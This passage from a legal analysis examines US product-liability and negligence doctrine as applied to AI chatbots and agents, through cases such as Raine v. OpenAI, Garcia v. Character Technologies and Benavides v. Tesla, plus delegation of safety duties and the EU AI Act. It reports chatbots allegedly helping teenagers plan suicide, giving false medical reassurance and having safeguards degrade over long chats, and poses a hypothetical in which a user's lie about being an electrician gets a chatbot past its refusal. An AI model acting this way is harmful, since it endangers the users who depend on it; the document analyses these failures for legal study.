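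The rule concerns foreseeable risks, whatever the maker intended, so it still applies when a provider objects that a general-purpose system has no single intended use against which to judge its design. ChatGPT writes poems, reviews contracts and talks about blood tests, and a precaution that suits one of these uses spoils another. That breadth makes it harder for a provider to foresee every danger and easier to excuse missing an obscure one, but it does not excuse a danger the provider has already measured. Goodrich never meant anyone to put its tyre on the wrong wheel, and its lawyer told the Texas Supreme Court at the 1996 hearing in *Uniroyal v. Martinez* that this was "an obvious misuse". The argument failed because the company had known of the mistake for years.

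An assistant's breadth may even help the injured person. Twerski and Henderson distinguish between whether a maker could have built a safer version of a product and whether the whole category does more harm than good. They write that American courts have never held a company liable because a whole category was too harmful. A claim that nobody should sell a health chatbot would therefore probably fail, because it objects to the whole category. But a person injured by a general assistant could argue that it should stop short of treatment plans, which would make it a safer version of the same product.

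### Is a chatbot a product?

All of this assumes that product liability applies. It covers products, but courts have usually treated software as a service and ideas as neither a product nor a service. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

The most important AI decision on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida. The company argued that it provided a service and that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive.

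On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She noted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content or report problems, and that the company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

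The ruling came early in the case, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Scenarica's *The Warning Label* points out that the parties settled in January 2026, as part of a package covering cases in four states, before any appeals court could consider the question.

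Lawyers read the order differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as an explicit rejection of the argument that software cannot be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. Conway's wording better fits the Chambers reading as a description of her own case, but Mondaq's article is right that no other court has to follow her.

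No American appeals court appears to have settled whether ChatGPT is a product by early December 2026. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together a dozen suits against OpenAI, whose filings there call ChatGPT a "software based service". A federal judge let another suit against OpenAI continue in April, but the ruling, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, concerned a parallel state case, not whether ChatGPT is a product. In the autumn, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

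Google has responded to the distinction that Conway drew. In May 2026, it moved to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the claims were about the chatbot's output, although the complaint described them as claims about design (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). New complaints still rely on design. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit, filed on November 4, over a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school laptop. Her lawyers allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and never alerted her school or her parents.

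Claims about wrong answers are the hardest to treat as design claims. What ChatGPT told Winters harmed him, much as the book harmed the mushroom eaters. His lawyers can point out that a book gives every reader the same text, whereas ChatGPT asked for his test results, wrote advice for him alone and, by their account, showed fewer disclaimers as he used it more. The drop in disclaimers looks like a feature of the app, but the sentence that his groin pain was "not something dangerous" looks like expression, unless a court accepts that a model's tendency to produce such sentences is part of its design.

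An injured person who lost on this point could still sue for negligence, as she could over a warning. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. She would have to show that a reasonable company would have changed the design instead of relying on a warning. Most states already judge designs by whether they were reasonable, so the evidence would be much the same as in a product liability case: how many users the warning protected, what the safer version would have cost, and when the company knew of the danger.

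## Does breaking the terms leave the user without a claim?

A person harmed by a chatbot's answer or an agent's action may have broken the usage terms, perhaps by skipping a check or asking for something the terms forbid. That breach does not defeat a tort claim by itself. Suppose a rental contract forbids eating in the car, and the brakes fail while the driver is eating. The rental company can charge her for cleaning up the crumbs, but her eating did not cause the brakes to fail. A waiver works differently, because a person who signs one gives up claims whether or not she breaks a rule.

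To use a breach of the terms against an injured user, the provider has to raise a defence that tort law recognises, such as misuse, assumption of risk, comparative fault or lack of causation.

### Turning a breach into a defence

Misuse means using a product in a way the maker did not intend. In most states it protects the maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, so a written ban can work against the company. OpenAI's terms show that it does not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis, but because companies seldom forbid things nobody does, the terms also suggest that OpenAI expected people to try.

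Assumption of risk applies to someone who knew of a particular danger and chose to face it. Hardly anyone opens the terms, so accepting them does not show that a user knew of the danger, even if the terms mention wrong answers, as providers will point out. A user can also know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing of the particular danger.

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame by percentage and the court cuts the award to match. The jury considers how far the user fell short of reasonable care, and she was not careless in breaking a term that no reasonable person in her place could have met.

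The provider can also argue that the user's conduct, rather than the product, caused the injury. But an accident can have several legal causes, and a user's careless act usually does not prevent the maker's conduct from being one of them if the maker should have expected that act.

### The press that took three hours to restart

On January 22, 1969, Paul Micallef was running a 150-foot printing press at a plant in Farmingdale, New York, when he found a speck on the plate that was spoiling the printed sheets. He told his foreman he was going to clean it off, and the foreman warned him to be careful. Operators cleaned plates while the press ran by holding a piece of plastic lightly against the spinning plate. On his second attempt, the rollers pulled in the plastic and his hand. The press had no guard there, and he could not reach the shut-off button.

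Micallef knew that his hand might get caught. But restarting the press took at least three hours, and it could print at least 20,000 sheets an hour, so stopping it for one speck could mean printing 60,000 fewer sheets. He could have reached the plate from another side, but he would have had to lean over and would have been more likely to scratch it. The manufacturer's engineers had watched the plant's workers clean the press while it ran. An engineer testified for Micallef that three kinds of guard were available, two of them for more than thirty years, and that none would have got in the way of cleaning.

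In *Micallef v. Miehle Co*, an appeals court ruled for the manufacturer under an older New York rule that manufacturers had no duty to protect people from obvious dangers. The state's highest court abandoned that rule. Cooke (1976) wrote for all seven judges that a manufacturer must avoid unreasonable risks in a product's intended use and in any "unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use". He placed responsibility on "the one in the best position to have eliminated those dangers". An obvious danger still counted, but only as evidence of whether Micallef, the plaintiff, had been careful enough.

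Micallef won no money from this decision. The court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had told the jury that Micallef "knew of the risk and assumed it", although the manufacturer had never pleaded that defence. Cooke also noted that nobody had given evidence of what the guards would have cost.

Workers in the trade customarily cleaned a press while it ran because stopping it lost three hours, and that custom made the practice foreseeable. The court did not base a separate rule on the lost time. The lost time probably also made Micallef look less careless, since few employers would want a worker to stop the press for every speck. The trial judge had remarked that a subordinate has little choice about obeying instructions.

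Users of AI face a similar trade-off. An office worker will skip most checks if they would take longer than the time the chatbot saves her, and the provider can foresee this. Anthropic even has direct evidence of such lapses, because it measured how many dangerous commands its testers approved. But a user who skips a one-minute check of a filing deadline can't argue that it would have taken too long, and a jury could fairly blame her.

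Cooke also adopted the reasoning of a New Jersey case about a worker who put his hand under the ram of a power press while his foot was on the pedal. The judges thought it would be anomalous to require a safety device and then excuse the manufacturer from liability for the injury the device would have prevented. By the same reasoning, if a provider should have built an automatic check because users approve dangerous commands, it cannot escape liability just because a user approved one.

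### The driver who had to keep watching

American juries have considered the duty to supervise an automated system mainly in cases about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts of one such case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

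On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had used the accelerator to go 62 miles per hour, above the system's limit of 45 for that road. He dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

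Each time McGee switched on the steering feature, the car displayed a message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, available on the car's touchscreen, limited the feature to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee had not read it. Tesla let drivers switch the feature on elsewhere. In three months the car had shut him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this and did not significantly restrict his use.

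Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, since he had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and that nothing had stopped him from braking. Bloom refused to end the case on that ground. McGee had also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the victims' experts said its design made drivers complacent. Bloom found the messages on the display closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. In Florida, a person who never read a warning usually cannot complain about its wording, but Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to reach.

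In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, and Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share:

- Tesla's share of the losses: $129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million.
- McGee's share: $129 million × 0.67 = $86.4 million, which the victims could not collect from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant.
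- Punitive damages against Tesla, which McGee's share did not reduce: $200 million.
- Total for Tesla: $242.6 million.

Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, according to Marquette Law School, so this case was unusual. When a driver or chatbot user sues over her own injury, her share of the blame counts against her, and the effect depends heavily on the state. Suppose she has lost $300,000 and sues for negligence.

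| Her share of the blame | California, New York: award falls in proportion | Florida, Texas: nothing if she is more than half to blame | Maryland, Virginia: nothing if she is at all to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 33% | $201,000 | $201,000 | $0 |
| 67% | $99,000 | $0 | $0 |

If McGee had been injured himself and a jury had put 67% of the blame on him, he would recover nothing under Florida's current rule, adopted in 2023.

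Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed briefs supporting Tesla. The coalition argues that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry and that the punitive damages are excessive (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber's page lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict may not stand.

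McGee plainly failed to look at the road, which anyone with a driving licence can do. In this respect the comparison favours a chatbot user who cannot tell that a medical answer is wrong, because she has done nothing similar. Someone who turns off an agent's safety checks and lets it work in her only copy of the company's accounts seems much more like McGee.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. They allege that it became his confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

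OpenAI replied in November 2025. Futurism quotes the company as arguing that, so far as anything caused the death, the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said he had broken several terms: users under 18 needed a parent's permission, nobody could bypass its safeguards, and its policies prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

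Finally, OpenAI argued that the claims are barred by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of content that others supply. This defence doesn't depend on anything Adam did, but OpenAI would have to persuade the court that it covers replies generated by its own model.

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest fact because they bear on what Adam knew and whether another warning would have changed anything. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversations. A jury would need to see what came after each referral.

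Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". Under the company's July 2022 guidelines, the model was supposed to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed them so that the model should stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, the Daily Journal reports, and gave the example of a chatbot that first suggests a hotline and much later gives an answer it should not. If that happened to Adam, some of what OpenAI calls bypassing may have been the safeguards weakening as he kept talking.

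The clause against using ChatGPT for self-harm seems the weakest of the three as a defence. OpenAI built safeguards for people in crisis because it knew some of them would talk to ChatGPT. If their distress counted as misuse, the company would escape liability in the cases the safeguards were meant for, which is the result the New Jersey court called anomalous.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. *Raine* is part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding has grown from a dozen suits to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

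### Age limits that nobody checks

A shop that sells alcohol cannot defend itself by pointing to a sign that says customers must be 21, because it is legally expected to ask for identification. An age limit in usage terms is often like that sign, with no check of users' ages. The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to verify ages and obtain parental consent (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

A 16-year-old can easily meet a condition that requires his parents' permission, since he can ask them. But the condition serves its purpose only if his parents are involved, and they may never hear of it. If he skips the step, the provider doesn't find out and serves him anyway. American law also generally lets minors cancel their contracts, which makes it awkward to hold him to this one.

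OpenAI would also have to show that the missing parental permission mattered. Many parents would let a teenager use ChatGPT for chemistry homework. If the Raines would have agreed, asking them would have changed nothing unless OpenAI had also told them about the danger or given them some control over the account.

Courts have often dismissed claims that a platform should have checked its users' ages when another user did the harm. A 13-year-old girl joined the social network MySpace by claiming to be 18, and a man she met there later assaulted her. Her family argued that MySpace should have verified ages, but in 2008 the Fifth Circuit held that section 230 protected the company. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), where a 15-year-old had told a dating app that he was an adult.

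Claims about the service's own design have done better. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits over social media and young people's mental health, let the plaintiffs pursue claims about missing age verification and weak parental controls. Judge Conway did the same in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case. A chatbot provider is less like MySpace than a social media company is, because the child is talking to the provider's own product and not to another user. But both judges ruled early in their cases, and no appeals court appears to have held that an unchecked age limit is a defect in itself.

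### Advice in place of a doctor

The case of Scott Winters, the former pastor with the blood clots, will test the clause that forbids users from relying on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice often came with spiritual guidance and led him to put off getting care.

OpenAI can hardly call this use unforeseeable when so many people ask ChatGPT about their health. The assumption of risk defense also looks weak if his account is right, because ChatGPT's last answer was that his symptom was not dangerous.

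Comparative fault is more promising for OpenAI. Winters could not evaluate a diagnosis of dysautonomia, so a jury should not blame him for accepting it. But he could have gone back to a doctor during the months he followed ChatGPT's guidance, and in October 2024 ChatGPT had advised him to see one. His lawyers will answer that doctors had already dismissed his symptoms and that ChatGPT gave him reasons to stay in his chair.

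The same facts also affect causation. OpenAI may argue that Winters would have ignored any further advice to see a doctor, or that another doctor would have dismissed him too. Winters needs evidence that he would have seen a doctor, and that the doctor would have got him moving or found the clots. The choice of state law could matter just as much. He lives in Florida and sued in California. If a jury found him 55% to blame, he would recover 45% of his losses under California's rule and nothing under Florida's current one.

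### Getting round a safeguard on purpose

A provider has its best case against an adult who knowingly defeats a safeguard and then gets hurt. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to add a circuit to his fuse box without switching off the power. It refuses, explains that the current could kill him and tells him to hire an electrician. He falsely replies that he is a licensed electrician with a colleague standing by. The chatbot gives him instructions, and he suffers a shock that seriously burns him.

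All the defences are strong here. The man knew the danger from the refusal. He could have met the condition simply by accepting that refusal, and his lie withheld the one fact the provider needed. He resembles Wilson Hood, who took the guards off his saw and lost his design claim, except that Hood did not know the blade could fly off. A jury might put 90% of the blame on the man, and he would then recover $30,000 of a $300,000 loss in California and nothing in Florida.

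Even so, the provider might be partly liable. Companies test their own models for ways around the safeguards, so they can foresee many of them. The effort the evasion took should matter too. If the chatbot complied the second time the man asked, and he had told no lies, a jury could doubt that there was much of a safeguard to evade. A court could normally establish what he did from the conversation log.

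The defence is also weaker when the person hurt is not the user who broke the terms. The families suing over the Florida State University shooting did not evade any safeguards. In one of those suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This foreseeability argument may succeed. If it fails, the gunman's breach of the terms would count only towards his own share of the blame, as McGee's inattention did in the case against Tesla.

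## When can a company pass a safety duty to someone else?

An AI provider can accept that someone should have tested its system or warned the people affected, but argue that this was another party's job. OpenAI's business terms support that argument by making the customer solely responsible for all use of the output, whether the customer is a bank, a law firm or a two-person business. Manufacturers have long made the same argument about safety equipment and warnings that they left to the next company in the supply chain. American courts sometimes accept it, depending mostly on who that company was and what the manufacturer knew about it.

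### Guards that buyers never fitted

In June 1966 John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, was working nights at a factory in Rahway, New Jersey. His foreman moved him to a ten-ton punch press he had never used. About every ten seconds, he placed a metal disc on it by hand and pressed a pedal to bring down the ram. After about 270 discs, he reached back to straighten one as his foot moved to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

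Havir, the manufacturer, had sold the press without any safety device around the ram. The custom of the trade was to leave that to buyers, and a state law required factory owners to fit one. The lower courts dismissed the case, but in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972) all seven judges of the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent it back for trial. An engineer had testified that buyers "almost never" fitted the devices. The judges held that a manufacturer who can feasibly install a needed safety device gets no immunity by expecting someone else to do it. They thought the public interest demanded more than "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser", and that only a duty on the manufacturer would ensure that every press had the device. The custom and the state law were relevant to whether Havir had been careless, but they did not settle it. New York's highest court later adopted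 this reasoning in the printing-press case.

The court agreed that the manufacturer, Havir, could not practicably supply every guardrail and gate, because they had to suit whatever the press was making. But a two-button device that keeps both of the operator's hands away from the ram would work for any normal task, so a jury could find that Havir should have built one in. AI safeguards divide in a similar way. A check that stops an agent from deleting files outside its own folder is useful to every customer, but only the hospital can decide which of its staff should review an answer about a patient.

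### Buyers who decline a safety device

In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses, Inc* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals instead ruled for the bus manufacturer. In 1988 a reversing school bus severely injured Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounds when a bus reverses, but the employer had declined it. The employer's president had worked there for more than thirty years and ran 190 buses. He said that the alarm "screams" and that neighbours in the residential area around the yard were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to be careful and sound the horn.

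In 2019, the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* restated three conditions for leaving the choice of a safety device to the buyer. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and actually know that the device is available. There must be normal uses in which the product is reasonably safe without the device. And the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for its own purposes. Clifford had made a decision about a particular device, but nothing suggests that Bexiga's employer ever did. In the New York Appellate Division's *Mariani v. Guardian Fences of WNY, Inc*, a truck backed over a worker whose employer testified that he "didn't know" an alarm was available, and the dealers who sold the truck could not get the design claim dismissed.

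*Fasolas* was a harder case because the buyer was a rental company and the person who died was its customer. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a nine-foot tree slid past its bucket into the open cab and crushed him. A door kit that might have saved him cost $800 to $1,000, and the rental company had paid about $22,000 for the loader. The jury awarded $1 million, half against the rental company and half against the manufacturer and distributor. The court ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor, partly because a rental company can sometimes be the informed buyer. It may know its customers and refuse to rent a machine for the wrong job.

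Judge Rivera dissented. She considered the manufacturer's duty to produce a safe product "nondelegable", meaning that the manufacturer keeps it even if someone else agrees to perform it. She would have made an exception only for someone who used the product or controlled its use, and had the necessary knowledge. Fasolas was the one who had to weigh the risk, and nobody had shown that he knew what the rental company knew. Her objection is especially strong for AI, since a bank's customer who talks to the bank's chatbot neither chose the model nor saw what its provider told the bank.

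A valid handover can also leave the injured person with less compensation. Nobody showed that the driver who hit Scarangella had sounded his horn, so her employer's substitute for the alarm apparently failed, but the manufacturer still wasn't liable. Workers' compensation law also protected her employer from an ordinary injury suit.

### Relying on someone else to give the warning

The duty to warn is easier to hand over than the duty to guard, because the next company only has to pass on information. The Supreme Court of California set out the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe from 1969 to 1979. The pipe carried no warning, and in 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's maker,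 Johns-Manville. It argued that it had no duty to warn Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest manufacturer of asbestos products in the country.

The court held that a supplier may leave warnings to its buyer if it proves two things. It must have adequately warned the buyer, or known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Special Electric met neither condition. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos, but nothing established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had been telling customers it was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody. The jury's verdict stood, assigning 18% of the fault to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye,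 dissenting in part, would have required a supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, and pointed out that a line in a sales contract costs almost nothing.

The rule comes from comment n to section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under the comment, a supplier who warns only its buyer must have reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. That depends on several things:

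- how serious and how likely the harm is;
- how much of a burden it would be to warn people directly;
- what the supplier knows, or could find out, about the buyer's reliability;
- whether the buyer has a motive to keep quiet, for instance because a warning would hurt its sales.

The drafters thought that "modern life would be intolerable" if people could never rely on others to do their duty. But the California court added that a supplier may not ignore known facts suggesting that its buyer will not do its duty. It cited with approval a 1990 case about ski bindings that did not release properly with some boots. The manufacturer could reasonably leave the warning to a rental shop because it had told the shop how to recognise and treat the boots, had no effective way to reach individual skiers, and knew that the shop had its own duty to its customers.

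Most AI providers can reach people more easily than the binding maker could. Even when a business builds its own app on a provider's model, each answer usually comes from the provider's servers, so the provider could add a caution to it.

### The doctor who was not there

A manufacturer of prescription drugs ordinarily has to warn only the prescribing doctor. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary because she knows both the drug and the patient. The rule assumes that she decides whether the benefit is worth the risk.

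In March 1963 Glynn Davis, aged 39, took oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, where posters urged people to "KO Polio". The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Within thirty days Davis had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. Six months before the clinic, the Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine caused less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. That was about the same as an adult's risk of catching the disease naturally. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had put this information in a leaflet with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist did not read it.

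In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), a majority of the Ninth Circuit panel held that Wyeth had to make sure warnings about its vaccine reached the public, either by giving them itself or by obliging its buyer to give them. The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but no doctor had weighed the risk for each person. Wyeth had also helped set up the clinics and knew they had no arrangements for giving warnings. One judge accepted Wyeth's argument that it had done enough by telling the local medical society, which ran the programme.

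In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit extended the exception to a company that had played a less active part. A nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed polio and lost the use of her legs. The nurse had read the leaflet, but nurses there did not pass on its warnings. Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would give the vaccine without a doctor's judgement, but its own expert witness testified that the industry knew most people got the vaccine at mass or county clinics. The court described these as "assembly line" places that often had neither the time nor the staff for individual decisions. Anita's mother had signed a form releasing the state from liability, but the court held that she could not accept a risk nobody had told her about.

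Some human reviewers of AI are like the missing doctor. Suppose an insurer's clerk has to approve 400 decisions by an AI system in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. The insurer's procedures show a human decision in every case, but the clerk has no time to make one. If the AI provider knows this, it is in Wyeth's position and cannot reasonably rely on the clerk.

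A consumer who asks ChatGPT about symptoms has no intermediary. OpenAI's policy that licensed professionals should be involved in tailored medical advice works much like the prescription label on the vaccine, because ChatGPT answers anyone, with or without a doctor. But Wyeth's warnings never reached Davis or Mrs Reyes, while OpenAI warns its users directly, so a court following the vaccine cases would still have to decide whether that warning was adequate.

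### A test for handing over a task

These cases rest on different doctrines, and no court has reduced them to one rule, but they fit a common test fairly well. A company can pass a safety task to someone who knows the danger and can act on it, if the company has reason to expect that they will.

| Who handed the task to whom | Did the receiver know the danger? | Could it act? | Was there reason to expect it would? | Did the handover protect the company? |
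|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press maker to factory owner | Probably | Yes | No, buyers almost never did | Not automatically; the court ordered a new trial |
| Bus maker to bus company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos broker to pipe maker | Not shown for crocidolite | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Binding maker to ski shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine maker to county clinic | Yes | Hardly, without time or staff | No | No |

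The test is more generous to companies than New Jersey's rule on design, under which a manufacturer that could feasibly have built in a safety device may be liable even if it had good reason to think the buyer would add one. A provider accused of an unsafe design therefore needs to pass the test but may still be liable. Passing comes closer to a full defence when the complaint is about warnings.

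### Banks, lawyers and small developers

A provider can most easily pass its safety duty to a large business with its own testers. A bank that uses a model to summarise loan files can run it on thousands of old files, compare the summaries with the originals and decide whether the time saved is worth the errors. The bank's position resembles that of Clifford's bus company. But Johns-Manville was also large and expert, and the broker still had to show that Johns-Manville knew the specific danger. If the provider's own tests show that the model sometimes drops minus signs from scanned tables, a bank that knows only that AI makes mistakes has not accepted that risk. The bank's tests also become outdated whenever the provider changes the model, so the provider can pass on the duty only if it gives the bank notice and time to test again.

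Lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients a duty to check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), for example, tells lawyers to verify it as much as the tool and the task require. Comment n lets a provider give some weight to such a duty. Leaving lawyers to check that cited cases exist is mostly reasonable, because they know that chatbots invent cases and can easily look them up. Some skip this check, but most lawyers probably do it, whereas factory owners almost never fitted guards. A company that sells a legal research tool has a weaker case for leaving this check to lawyers, because software can confirm that the citations in every filing exist, just as the two-button device worked for every job.

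Whether a doctor can check a model's output depends on the task. She can check a suggested dose against a reference book, but she may have no way to check a risk score computed from dozens of measurements, except by redoing the diagnosis without it. In that case, even a licensed doctor who knows the score can be wrong cannot act on that knowledge.

Small developers are the least able to take on a safety duty. Suppose two people build a chatbot that advises tenants, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When Meta released one such model, Llama 3.1, in 2024, it told developers in the documentation to do safety testing for their own applications, and its licence made them solely responsible for deciding whether the model was suitable. The two developers can write 200 typical questions and ask a housing adviser to check the answers. If she finds no serious errors, statisticians'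 usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) still allows a true error rate of up to 1.5%. At 20,000 questions a month, that could mean up to 300 serious errors a month. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no serious errors. At three minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours.

The model's supplier can reasonably answer that it may not know who downloaded the model or for what, and comment n takes account of how hard it is to reach people. Suppliers of raw materials have a related defence, which a California appeals court used in 1998 to protect a company whose silicone another firm had made into breast implants. The court required that the material not be inherently dangerous, that the supplier sell it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, that the buyer change it substantially, and that the supplier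 have only a limited role in the final product. Two people who add instructions and a chat window to a finished model are not sophisticated buyers in that sense, and they have hardly changed the model. A court might also refuse to compare a model with silicone.

Dividing the testing between the model's supplier and the developers seems fairer here than putting it all on either party. The supplier can test for dangers that arise in nearly every use, such as invented facts, and publish the results. The developers can test whether the chatbot knows their city's rules on eviction. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for dangerous patterns and fix the model for everyone. Some statutes settle the separate question of whether a one-sided licence binds a small business at all.

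### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act assigns these tasks by law. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. Article 9 requires providers first to identify the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, then to remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. For the risks that remain, providers must add controls where appropriate, and give deployers information and, where needed, training. When choosing these measures, they must consider the knowledge and experience they can expect a deployer to have.

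Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions they can understand, including how accurate the system is and when using it may be risky. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An insurer that left 400 decisions a day to one clerk would struggle to meet that standard. These duties closely match the American test. Deployers learn of the danger through Article 13 and get the means to act through Article 14, and Article 26 gives providers a reason to expect deployers to act. But Article 9 requires providers to try safer design before relying on instructions.

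Usage terms still matter under the Act, because a system's risk class depends partly on the purpose its provider states in its instructions and advertising. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the duties in Articles 9 to 14. The original provider must normally cooperate and share information, but it need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's ban on using output for employment decisions about a person may well be a clear enough statement. The employer would then have a legal duty to manage risks it cannot investigate properly, although it could have avoided this by obeying the ban.

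None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, in force since July 27. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices was delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

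### The moral crumple zone

Even when a handover fails legally, people may still blame the person at the end of the chain. In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. She argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, even though a valve had stuck open and the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it.

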